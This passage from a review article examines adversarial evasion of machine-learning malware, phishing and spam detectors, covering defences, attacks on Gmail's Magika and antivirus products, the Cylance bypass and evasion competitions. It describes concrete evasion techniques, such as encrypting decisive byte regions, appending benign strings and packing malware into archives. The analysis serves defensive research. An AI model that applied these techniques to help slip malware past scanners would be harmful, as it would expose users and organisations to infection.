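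Concept drift complicates the defence further. Over three years, detectors that were never updated had an average F1 score of 26.7%, or 29.5% with hardening. Updating hardened detectors monthly on ordinary apps raised their F1 score to 47.9%, but also raised the evasion rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each update included new adversarial examples, the F1 score was 49.0% and the evasion rate was 0.6%. The attack strategies in this test stayed fixed while the detectors changed, so the 0.6% rate doesn't measure evasion by an attacker who also keeps learning.

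Two other studies report near-total protection against the attack used in training. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and Bošanský (2024) hardened a model that classifies reports of a program's behaviour, a type used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. After a few rounds of training, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. They also offer a theoretical guarantee, but only for a defined set of changes. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked and retrained a random forest on three families of Windows malware. One round of retraining often left the detector vulnerable. Evasion rates were as high as 90% among the ordinary and once-retrained models. Repeated rounds reduced the rates to between 0% and 1.89%, and a successful evasion could take up to a hundred times as many queries.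 They tested the final models with the same attack tool that supplied the training examples.

### Vectors with no working file

Rullo questions whether attacks are a dependable source of training data at all. Let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be all versions of a malicious program $m$ that keep its function, and let $D(m') = 0$ mean that the detector classifies a version as benign. The evading versions are

$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) : D(m') = 0\}$$

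This set may be empty, in which case every attack must fail. Even if it isn't, no fixed number of attempts guarantees success for every program, detector and attack. A defender who needs 50 adversarial samples for training may therefore get none.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the set of adversarial samples could be empty. $\mathcal{V}(m)$ contains every program that does what the malware does, including ones written from scratch, and the detector would have to catch all of them. A detector that flags every file does this trivially, but a useful one would have to recognise the behaviour in any form. An empty set is much more plausible if the attacker can make only a few kinds of change, as in the five-feature example, where no addition was enough to evade detection.

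Rullo's own experiment suggests that complete failure is rare against MalConv, except with weak attacks. It applied 11 attacks to 285 Windows programs, five from each of 57 malware families, with at most 15 steps for white-box attacks and 80 for black-box ones. Together, the attacks produced versions that evaded detection for all but 1.7% of the programs, and for at least one program in every family. The most successful attack alone failed on only 3.5% of the programs. Weak attacks often failed completely, and one that altered a few header fields produced no evading version for 98% of the programs.

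Rullo reports an average of 1.383 evading files per original for each attack. Across all attacks, the total of 4,336 files comes to about 15 per original. However, Rullo did not run the altered programs, so more than 1.7% of the originals may have no working evading version.

The stronger objection to training on adversarial files is that even a large number of them may teach the detector little. MalConv originally caught only one of ten recent samples from the Vflooder family. Retraining its last layer with five files from one attack let it catch all ten, but retraining with 49 files from the most productive attack let it catch only four. Those 49 files were very similar in the features MalConv extracts. An attack designed to evade a detector doesn't necessarily produce varied files.

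Phantomware avoids programs altogether. MalConv reduces a file to 128 numbers before its last layer classifies it, and Phantomware generates such lists of numbers directly. It starts from benign files that lie close to the malware or at the outer edge of the benign data, and moves each one towards the malware:

$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha \Delta, \qquad \Delta_i = (\mu_{M,i} - \mu_{G,i})\, w_i$$

Here $g$ is the vector of a benign file, $\mu_M$ and $\mu_G$ are the averages for the malware family and the chosen benign files, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is close to 1 for the numbers that separate the two groups best. Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 128, and $\Delta = (0.6,\ 0.01)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a benign file at $(0.3,\ 0.4)$ gives the vector $(0.6,\ 0.405)$, which Phantomware labels as malware. There may be no file with that vector,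 but the method produces as many vectors as the defender wants, even from a single malicious sample.

Rullo tested this on new malware campaigns, training MalConv on five samples of a family and testing it on the next ten. With 50 generated vectors per family, MalConv caught 558 of the 570 test samples across all 57 families (98%), up from 510 (89%). False alarms rose from under 1% of benign files to between 1% and 8%. Using 500 vectors instead of 50 made no clear difference.

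Part of the improvement may come from the detector becoming stricter. Lowering MalConv's alarm threshold would also catch more malware and flag more benign files, and Rullo did not compare the models at equal false-alarm rates. Retraining on files from all 11 attacks worked about as well for most families and also produced more false alarms. Generating those files took 655 minutes per family, compared with about six minutes for Phantomware.

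In a transfer attack, the retrained detector caught 96% of adversarial files prepared against the original MalConv. The study does not report direct attacks on the retrained detector. The generated vectors also cause the problem shown in the five-feature example, since a vector labelled as malware may belong to a harmless program. This would be consistent with the rise in false alarms.

### Detectors that take a vote

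Researchers can measure the protection from adversarial training only against the attacks they have. A certified detector, by contrast, comes with a proof that no change within a stated size will alter its verdict, regardless of the attacker's method or knowledge. The proof usually relies on the detector classifying many partial or altered copies of a file and taking a vote among the results.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that cuts a file into consecutive chunks of equal size, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a malicious program of 500,000 bytes is cut into 1,000 chunks of 500 bytes, with 700 votes for "malware" and 300 for "benign". An attacker who overwrites bytes in one chunk can change only that chunk's vote. Changing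 199 votes would leave 501 against 499, so the program would still be classified as malware, while changing 200 would tie the vote.

The number of changed bytes this guarantee covers depends on where they are. It covers the overwriting of any continuous block of 99,001 bytes, because such a block touches at most 199 chunks. For scattered changes it covers only 199 bytes, because changing one byte in each of 200 chunks might be enough to change the verdict.

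Other detectors make the copies at random. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes bytes at random, which gives a certificate in terms of edit distance, the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Suppose each copy loses every byte with a probability of 99%, and 95% of the copies of a malicious file get the label "malware". If an attacker replaces $k$ bytes, a copy contains none of them with probability $0.99^k$. Such copies are the same as copies of the original, so the share of "malware" votes can fall by at most $1 - 0.99^k$. The verdict is safe as long as

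$$0.95 - (1 - 0.99^k) > 0.5$$

which holds for up to 59 bytes. The detector can only estimate the 95% from a sample of copies, so in practice the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but leaves less of the program to classify, which makes mistakes on ordinary files more likely.

A bound of 59 or 199 bytes is of little use against malware authors, who can add megabytes to a file, whereas people attacking image classifiers must keep their changes small. In the example with 1,000 chunks, an attacker can tie the vote by appending 400 benign-looking chunks (200,000 bytes) and reverse it with a few more, without changing any of the original votes. This fits Ponte and colleagues' explanation for the modest scores of certified detectors in *EXE-Bench*.

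A certificate is also useful only for malware that the detector already recognises. If the detector classifies an unaltered malicious program as benign, a proof that small changes won't alter this verdict doesn't help the defender.

Researchers can adapt the definition of a small change to the attack. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) works with groups of features instead of bytes, removing some groups and adding noise. It targets metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code with each copy. A limit on features can allow large changes to the file if they affect few features, but an attacker may still be able to exceed the limit.

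### Detectors that additions cannot fool

The detectors mentioned earlier whose score can only rise when features are added offer a different kind of guarantee, which covers any number of additions but no other changes. If an attacker can only add features, Rullo's set of evading versions is empty for every app such a detector catches.

The simplest way to do this is to ignore evidence that an app is benign. Without its three negative weights, the five-feature detector gives the malicious app a score of 3.0 whatever the attacker adds. But the harmless app with features 2 and 4, which used to score −0.8, now scores 1.0 and causes a false alarm.

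In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced the loss of accuracy with a detector called MalSets. It turns the name of each Android feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across the features. If the largest value in one position is 0.7, adding a feature with 0.1 leaves it at 0.7, and adding one with 0.9 raises it to 0.9. MalConv also keeps only the strongest response of each filter, but some of those responses count towards "benign", which is how appended bytes fool it. In MalSets, a larger value can only raise the malware score.

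MalSets processes feature names as text, so it can also use features that were not in its training data. This matters for Android, where 85% of the distinct features in the researchers' test period had not appeared in the training year. Five families of attacks, including white-box ones, never evaded the detector. Under attack, it also had the highest F1 score of the tested detectors, and it was among the best on unaltered apps.

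Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation out of their threat model, although both are feasible. Malware authors can remove features by encrypting suspicious text or performing a suspicious action in another way, which can lower the score. In the five-feature example, a malware author who steals the data without triggering feature 1 lowers the score by 2.0, with or without the negative weights.

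## Tests of deployed security products

Most of the detectors in the laboratory experiments were single models that researchers had trained themselves. A commercial product combines its models with other checks. It may compare a file with signatures of known malware, apply hand-written rules, look the file up in the vendor's online database and watch what the program does when it runs. The vendor can also update the models or the other checks at any time. A file that fools a model in a laboratory therefore may not evade a product containing a similar model.

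How much the other checks help depends on how the product combines them. If any one check can block a file, each additional check gives the attacker more work, but the false alarms add up. Five checks that each flag 0.3% of benign files, with no overlap, together flag 1.5%. In other products, one component decides which checks a file gets, or can overrule them, and an attacker may only have to fool that component.

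*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what a team at Microsoft learned from attacking its own organisation's machine-learning systems, which had millions of users. The team knew every component and all the model parameters, yet its attacks seldom worked on the first attempt. The researchers suggest that a system should stop answering someone who submits several suspicious inputs. They also found that weaknesses often lay in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to process data they were not built for. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. The examples come largely from vision systems, so they show how products fail in general but don't measure how often malware gets past a security product.

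### Gmail's file-type model

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too much computation, so Gmail first looks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner specialised in that type, such as a PDF scanner. One of the components that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the PDF scanner may never receive it.

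*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, tested how easily an attacker could cause this. The public version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail at the time, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a live product. They adapted greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to shortlist replacements, to change as few bytes as possible.

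In the first test, the altered files did not have to open. Changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases across 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types. The second test covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and allowed changes only to bytes that a format leaves free, such as comments and names. The attack then needed 13 bytes to succeed in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes it always succeeded. The two tests used different files, so the comparison is rough, but keeping the format valid seems to have required only a few more bytes. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file.

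Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. A 13-byte change is therefore 0.8% of what the model reads, even if it is a tiny share of a file of several megabytes. That proportion is about as large as in many attacks on images.

These percentages measure how often the attack misled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. For the whole system, the study offers a single demonstration, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to an account that the researchers controlled. The conditions were favourable in several ways:

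- The researchers chose a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that signatures would not stop it.
- Gmail also has rules that identify files without Magika, partly by their names. The researchers had to get around these as well, and the resulting file might not open normally on every recipient's computer.
- The study gives no delivery result for the same file without the altered bytes, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

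The researchers also checked that the malware still worked only for the files in the demonstration, not for all the formats they tested.

The researchers argue that an attacker would have good reason to use adversarial examples against Gmail, because misleading the file-type model takes less work than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. This is plausible for someone who already has malware that signatures miss. It is less clear whether the attacker would need gradients. The researchers mention that the attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best, but they don't report how much worse this would do.

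### A private model that differs from the public one

The researchers then looked for a defence that would let Google keep publishing Magika. The simplest was to retrain the network from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters secret. With 10 changed bytes, an attack prepared on one retrained copy succeeded against another in 35% of cases, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. But an attacker can train many copies and look for changes that fool all of them at once. As the number of copies grew, this attack became nearly as effective as a direct one.

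Other defences had the same weakness. In one, the private model read bytes from slightly different, secret positions in the file. This worked well against an attacker with one substitute model, but ensembles of up to 4,096 substitutes raised the attack's success rate above 90%.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15 bytes. Even at 97% accuracy, a mail service of Gmail's size would misidentify an enormous number of harmless attachments. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training examples did still succeeded almost every time.

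The defence Google adopted borrows from AES, a widely used encryption standard that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. AES normally applies at least ten rounds of scrambling, each of which depends on a secret key. The private model applies only one round to the 1,536 bytes before they reach the network, both in training and in use. The same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block, so the network can still learn to recognise the scrambled beginning of a PDF. An attacker without the key can't work out how a change to the file will alter the network's input. More rounds made the network much less accurate, probably because similar blocks then have nothing recognisable in common. A single round takes less than a microsecond per file.

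To test the defence, the researchers simulated an attacker who trains 512 substitute models, each with a different key, and prepares examples that fool all of them. When the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since changing many bytes at random also occasionally fools the model. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

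The 20% rate applies to transfer attacks with a budget of 50 altered bytes, and many formats have room for far more. An attacker who can query the protected model directly succeeds more often, and one who obtains the key can compute gradients as before. The defence removes the advantage that the public model gave attackers. The researchers acknowledge that it may not suit malware detection. File types have very distinct patterns that survive some scrambling, but the differences between malicious and benign programs are more subtle.

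### Eleven antivirus products

Magika identifies file types and doesn't detect malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested malware detection in 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. They used the products' static scans of Windows programs, and each scan returned only a verdict of malicious or benign.

The researchers compared a product's verdicts on many altered copies of a program to work out which bytes the verdict depended on. In 93% of cases there were fewer than 20 such bytes, in programs of up to a megabyte. The researchers checked their results against ClamAV, one of the products, because its signatures are public. When they could locate the signature in the file, the bytes they had found overlapped with it 97% of the time. They then trained a neural network for each product to predict its verdicts and the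 location of the decisive bytes. On new files, the networks predicted 97% of the verdicts correctly and found 85% of the decisive bytes.

The table compares three ways of altering malware. The first uses a genetic search to choose content from benign programs and adds it to the malware. The second rewrites parts of the malware's code. Both appeared in earlier research as adversarial attacks on malware detectors. The third encrypts only the regions that the network predicts are decisive, and the malware decrypts them when it runs.

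| Method | Average evasion rate | Range across the 11 products | Size of the change relative to the file | Altered programs that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding benign content | 9.4% | 1.8% to 35.6% | 345% | 92% |
| Rewriting code | 20.9% | 5.3% to 55.2% | 11% | 81% |
| Encrypting the decisive regions | 83.8% | 75.0% to 92.5% | 3% | 92% |

A likely reason for the gap is that the static scans rely heavily on matching patterns. Added benign content can change the verdict of a model such as MalConv, but it leaves intact any pattern that a signature matches. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Yang and colleagues copied predicted regions into harmless programs, and nine of the 11 products raised false alarms on between 51% and almost 100% of those programs.

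The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two methods, because they searched for evasive versions using the outputs of the researchers' substitute networks rather than those of the products. The researchers had also trained these networks to withstand added benign content. A search that queried the products directly might have done better.

The third method succeeded by using a neural network to locate the bytes to hide and ordinary encryption to hide them. This is closer to the packing that malware authors have long used, applied to a small part of the file. Unlike attacks on images, it didn't exploit an error that a model in the product had learned.

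Updates weakened the attack slowly. Over seven months, the evasion rate of previously altered files fell by an average of 7 percentage points across the seven products the researchers could track, and by 16 points for Windows Defender. Malware in circulation would probably become easier to detect sooner, because vendors collect and analyse it, while these files stayed in isolated test environments.

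The evasion rates cover only static scans, not the complete products. A file that passes a static scan may still trigger an alarm when it runs or when the product consults the vendor's servers. Yang and colleagues concentrated on malware with fewer than 20 decisive bytes, which favours the attack. The shares of programs that still worked come from a separate test on 48 samples. If they hold for all the files, about 77% of the malware would evade the scan and still work after the encryption.

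### Cylance

The antivirus company Cylance built its product around machine learning, and it needed fewer signature updates than traditional antivirus products. *Cylance, I Kill You!*, published in July 2019 by two researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, reports that the product's neural network used 7,000 features, many of which depended on text strings in the file. The network treated strings from one popular, harmless program as such strong evidence that a file was benign that appending them to malware was usually enough to avoid detection. The attack worked for all of the ten most prevalent types of malware in May 2019 and for 88.5% of a larger set of 384 malicious files.

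Researchers had found the same weakness in MalConv, but the attackers used a different method. They studied the software by hand, although they could have computed gradients from the model's parameters, which were on the customer's computer. They said they were not AI experts. The analysis, attack and write-up took about a week in total, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* (2019).

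Cylance's product had a second mechanism, a list of exceptions that could overrule the network for certain families of programs. The list didn't stop the attack, and it helped the researchers guess which harmless program the network might favour. When they ran altered malware on machines protected by the product, nothing blocked it.

Cylance disputed that the method was universal and put its success rate at 50% in internal tests. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant in its public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), because even at 50% an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked. Within days, Cylance added checks for manipulated features, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. It said these changes fully fixed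 the problem. Skylight Cyber reported in September that the attack still worked on the home edition, but it had not been able to test the corrected business edition.

In its notice, the CERT Coordination Center also predicted that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough freedom. It based this on the similarity between Cylance's network and networks that researchers had deceived in face recognition and self-driving cars, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. The prediction was reasonable, but it assumed that results on images carry over. Better evidence was available by then, because Kolosnjaji and colleagues and Suciu and colleagues had attacked MalConv with appended bytes in 2018. The Center advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Skylight Cyber recommended the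 same, which would mean giving up some of the promised savings of a product based purely on AI.

### Proofpoint

The other well-known case from 2019 is a transfer attack on Proofpoint's e-mail filter, which wrote spam scores into message headers that outsiders could sometimes read. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the vulnerability, states that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the scoring model and use the copy to learn how to write messages that score well. AVID (2023), a database of failures in AI systems, adds that the researchers used what they had learned to get past the live system.

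Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that a copy of the model is of little use, though it doesn't deny that outsiders could make one. The score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine that produced it dealt only with spam, not with viruses or other malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a second engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient, so an attacker could not copy it in the same way. The company rated the severity 3.7 out of 10 and advised customers to stop their servers from returning messages that contained the scores.

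A vendor has an interest in playing down such a flaw, but these are specific reasons why a good copy of one model might not defeat the whole product. The vulnerability record gives no success rate against a complete, up-to-date installation, so the case is stronger evidence that outsiders can copy a deployed model than that the copy lets them deliver spam. Neither account depends on gradients. An attacker who knows which words raise or lower a score can choose better words without further mathematics, much as with the spam filters of 2004.

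### The evasion competitions, 2019 to 2021

Competitions fall between tests of laboratory models and tests of products. The attackers are independent of the defenders and can use any method, and the organisers run the altered malware to check that it still works.

In the first competition, held in August 2019, contestants had to get 50 malicious Windows programs past three models. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the models were open source and contestants had full access to them, so they could have used gradients. Each program earned one point for each model it evaded. Ceschin (2019), in *ROOTS 2019 Talk*, reported that his team had earned all 150 points with an automatic method. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports a provisional score of 133 for a contestant from an antivirus company. The organisers' summary, Hacktivity's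 *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), concludes that finding one general method against all three models was not very hard. It lists packing, appended data and added sections among the techniques, none of which requires a gradient.

The 2020 competition was harder for the attackers. Two of the three detectors were secret, and contestants received only verdicts. Teams could also enter detectors of their own, which had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, raise false alarms on no more than 1% of benign files and answer within five seconds. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winning detector, PEberus, which flags a file if any of its components does. The components included:

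- four sets of boosted trees with different features or training data, none of which used the easily altered file headers;
- a model whose score can only rise when an attacker adds content;
- signatures of well-known malware families;
- simple checks for the places where attackers tend to hide added content;
- a memory of malicious files, to recognise slightly altered versions of them.

The table shows how many of the working attack files evaded each detector.

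| Detector | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| The detector in second place | 58% |
| The organisers' baseline, a single set of boosted trees | 94% |

A genetic search that added content from benign programs, the attack most similar to published adversarial attacks, never succeeded against PEberus. Self-signed certificates, which make a program look as if a known publisher had released it, worked for 18% of the files. Only one team got all 50 programs past PEberus, by hiding each one in encoded form inside another program that unpacked it at run time. The encoding left a static detector with little to analyse, and because of the time limit, Quiring and colleagues had not included a detector that runs the program.

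That team won the attack round. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) explain that this old form of obfuscation defeats models that read raw bytes, and that adding unused function imports defeats models that rely on how often features occur. The winners did use some knowledge of machine learning. They had built the detector that came second, and they needed only 741 queries because they tested their files on their own models before submitting them. But Quiring and colleagues concluded that most attackers seemed to have ignored the learning component and relied on their expertise with malware. They expect systematic queries to become more common as detectors improve.

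The 2020 results also depended on checking that altered programs still worked. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), an account by one of the organisers, reports that a software error made the system accept every altered program in the last five days, even those that crashed. One contestant took the lead in the final hours but lost it when the organisers found the error.

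In 2021, no contestant achieved a perfect score against the malware detectors. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that contestants submitted almost 90,000 files and that the best detectors missed less than 0.2%. The leading contestants still got between 25 and 32 programs past all the detectors, because they could keep trying after failed submissions. A system can therefore look much safer when measured by the share of attempts that get through than by how many of an attacker's programs eventually do. The winning team evaded detectors 196 times and used about one submission for every two evasions. It had also entered the best detector, and the organisers attribute part of its success to that inside knowledge. The reported methods again relied on obfuscation, such as unpacking a hidden program in memory.

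The 2021 competition had a separate phishing track, with detectors built by the organisers. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a detector that reads a page's HTML. Contestants, including the first-placed team from Kaspersky, had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven models each gave a phishing probability below 0.1, while screenshots of the pages stayed exactly the same. Four contestants achieved a perfect score, and most needed an average of only five to eight queries per success. This agrees with the laboratory results on phishing. However, the screenshot rule barely restricted contestants, because the detectors read the code, not the image.

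### Optimisation compared with ordinary packing

Of these tests, only the one on Gmail used gradients to choose changes to a file and then tried the result on a deployed system. This was possible because Google had published the model. The people who attacked Cylance, and probably the contestants in 2019, could also have computed gradients, but found simpler methods sufficient. Researchers and contestants who searched for benign content to add did poorly against systems that combined several kinds of check.

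CUJO AI ran a small experiment comparing the winning attack of 2020 with cruder methods. The organiser submitted ten of the original malicious programs, and three altered versions of each, to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines.

| Version | Average share of engines that detected it |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 79% |
| Winning entry | 62% |
| Malware with sections of meaningless data added | 65% |
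| Malware in an ordinary self-extracting archive | 53% |

Adding meaningless data worked almost as well as the winning entry. The archive worked better, and anyone can make one with common software. It evaded some traditional engines and some that use machine learning. Some engines flagged the winning entry but not the original, so an alteration can also trigger detection.

Ten files are too few to rank the methods, and the engines on VirusTotal don't always behave like the products that customers install. Packing doesn't defeat every detector, and in the *PhantomCall* experiments it didn't defeat two neural networks. An attacker facing only such a network would gain a lot from an adversarial attack. Against VirusTotal's mix of engines, putting the malware in an archive was enough to hide it from about a third of the engines that had recognised it.

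## Observed attacks and surveys of practitioners

In July 2022, researchers and people from industry met at Dagstuhl, a seminar centre in Germany, to discuss the security of machine learning. Some industry participants repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Soon afterwards, six researchers from universities and companies began looking for evidence of what attackers do. Their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), concluded that attackers use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning, and that practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial attacks.

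The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. This is weak evidence on its own, because an evasion appears in the database only if someone notices it, works out the method and reports it.

### Phishing pages that a deployed detector misjudged

Next, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a well-known security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to judge by hand. The researchers examined these phishing pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A detector can fail on such pages even if the phisher did not try to evade it.

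The researchers then looked at a small part of the remainder. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of MITRE's record of the case, gives counts of the tricks used. The most common were writing the company's name in a different style (25), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some phishers left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12) or stretched the real one (11). Including a few rarer tricks, the counts total 147, so some pages used more than one. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, these techniques have been known for decades.

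It is less clear how many of these pages reached a victim. According to the copied record, other components of the company's system still identified the phishing. Three of the same researchers later helped study pages from late 2022 that had got past a company's detector, probably the same one. That study, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), reports that users did see those pages. Most were so poorly made that a visitor would probably have become suspicious, but some closely resembled the real site.

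Draganovic and colleagues showed examples of both kinds to 126 participants without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some of the well-made pages deceived most of them, even IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others. A page that evades a detector by simple means can therefore still deceive the person who sees it.

Later work on phishing had similar findings. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examined real pages that detectors had missed and found relatively simple strategies, such as removing the logo. It also found failures that no attacker caused. Some detectors compare pages with a fixed list of brands, which goes out of date when a company changes its logo or redesigns its website.

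There is no comparable collection of real evasions for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade these detectors, and describes blind changes to the traffic as the most practical attack. The first claim comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the 2026 paper adds no new evidence for it.

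### The cheapest route

Gilmer and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that attackers would choose easier methods. For each scenario in the literature, they asked whether a motivated attacker would prefer adversarial examples to an attack that involves no machine learning. One scenario was a checkpoint where a face recogniser admits only people on a list. Researchers had fooled such a recogniser with special glasses, but if a guard is also watching, an attacker would do better with a good prosthetic disguise that deceives both. Gilmer and colleagues added that companies often deploy malware classifiers knowing that a motivated attacker could fool them, but do so where few attackers have much reason to try, for example against known malware used by unsophisticated criminals.

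The argument is a comparison of costs. If a method costs $c$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $s$, an attacker who can keep trying pays $c/s$ per success on average. Optimisation is worth using only if

$$\frac{c_{\text{opt}}}{s_{\text{opt}}} < \frac{c_{\text{simple}}}{s_{\text{simple}}}$$

If blurring a logo costs one dollar of labour and gets one page in ten past the detector, each success costs 10 dollars. An optimised page that costs 50 dollars and evades the detector nine times in ten costs about 56 dollars per success, so the phisher is better off blurring logos. This inequality shows which disguise to use, but not whether it is worth its cost at all, which the inequality of Dalvi and colleagues determines.

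The comparison changes if the attacker has only one attempt. Someone trying to get into one particular company may be willing to pay 50 dollars for a 90% chance, because a failed attempt could alert the company's security staff. The argument is therefore strongest for mass phishing, spam and common malware. It applies less to attackers with a single valuable target, whose tools are also less likely to end up in a large collection of samples.

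Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues also studied, illustrates why optimising an attack may be harder in practice than in a laboratory. Its first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. All the layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and is not immediate, so a spammer gets no prompt score to guide a search. A message also has to pass every layer.

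The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of an attack's effort. In the phishing track of the 2021 evasion competition, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first of all the contestants to submit a solution. Both teams relied on their own expertise. The winners may have saved queries by spending more of their own time, which the ranking did not count.

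Researchers rarely measure this labour. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and those figures covered expenses but not working time. Seventy-eight considered only deep learning, although systems like Facebook's use much more than deep learning. The researchers also argued that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

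### Attacks that nobody recognises

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* overstates the evidence. In their conference talk, the researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports more cautiously that the researchers failed to identify any attacker who computes gradients.

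One reason for caution is how the phishing pages were selected. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe computes how confident it is that a page imitates a known brand. It reports phishing if the confidence is high, treats the page as benign if it is low, and queues only the pages in between for experts. An attack that pushes the confidence just below the upper threshold would therefore still leave the page for an expert to see. If the attacker pushes it low enough, the page passes as benign and no expert sees it. If the 9,000 samples came from such a queue, they leave out the most successful evasions, whether simple or optimised.

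An expert who sees an optimised page may not recognise it as one. In the study by Lee and colleagues, participants mostly rated the altered logos as very similar to the originals. A slightly blurred logo could come from an algorithm, a careless phisher or ordinary image compression, and an expert cannot tell which from the screenshot alone.

What experts can conclude from finding no optimised pages depends on how reliably they recognise them. Suppose they examine 100 randomly chosen evasive pages and find no sign of optimisation. If they would recognise every optimised page, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all evasive pages are optimised, because $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. If they would recognise only one in ten, they can be equally confident only that the share is below about 30%.

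A defender who has the original input can look for statistical evidence of an adversarial change. On a linear model with $n$ weights of size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, whereas random changes of the same size typically shift it by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For an image of 784 pixels, the adversarial shift is about 28 times larger. Defenders usually know the original of a phishing logo, so they can check whether a change lowered the score suspiciously far. This comparison is harder for malware because its authors don't normally publish an unaltered version.

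Collections of attacks that got past defences are also incomplete. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, analysed ten months of phishing messages from five companies. The messages had evaded every layer of security, but the recipients had recognised and reported them. A message that also deceived its recipient would be missing from the data unless someone discovered it later.

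These objections weaken the claim that attackers never optimise, but they include no example of an attacker who did. The finding that simple tricks get phishing past a deployed model holds whether or not attackers optimise.

### If optimisation becomes cheaper

The cheapest-route argument depends on current prices. Much of the cost of an optimised attack is skilled labour, such as building a substitute model, writing the search and checking that the altered object still works. AI agents that write and test code can do part of this work. If an agent reduced the cost of the optimised page in the example from 50 dollars to 5, each success would cost about 5.60 dollars, compared with 10 dollars per success for blurring logos by hand. But agents can also blur logos, and if that reduced the cost of the simple change from a dollar to 10 cents, each success would cost one dollar and the simple method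 would again be cheaper.

The effect of agents therefore depends on whether they reduce the work of optimisation by more than they reduce the work of simple tricks. They might, since optimisation needs more expertise to begin with. But making the work easier would not remove every obstacle, because a spammer with an excellent search program still gets no quick feedback from a system like Facebook's.

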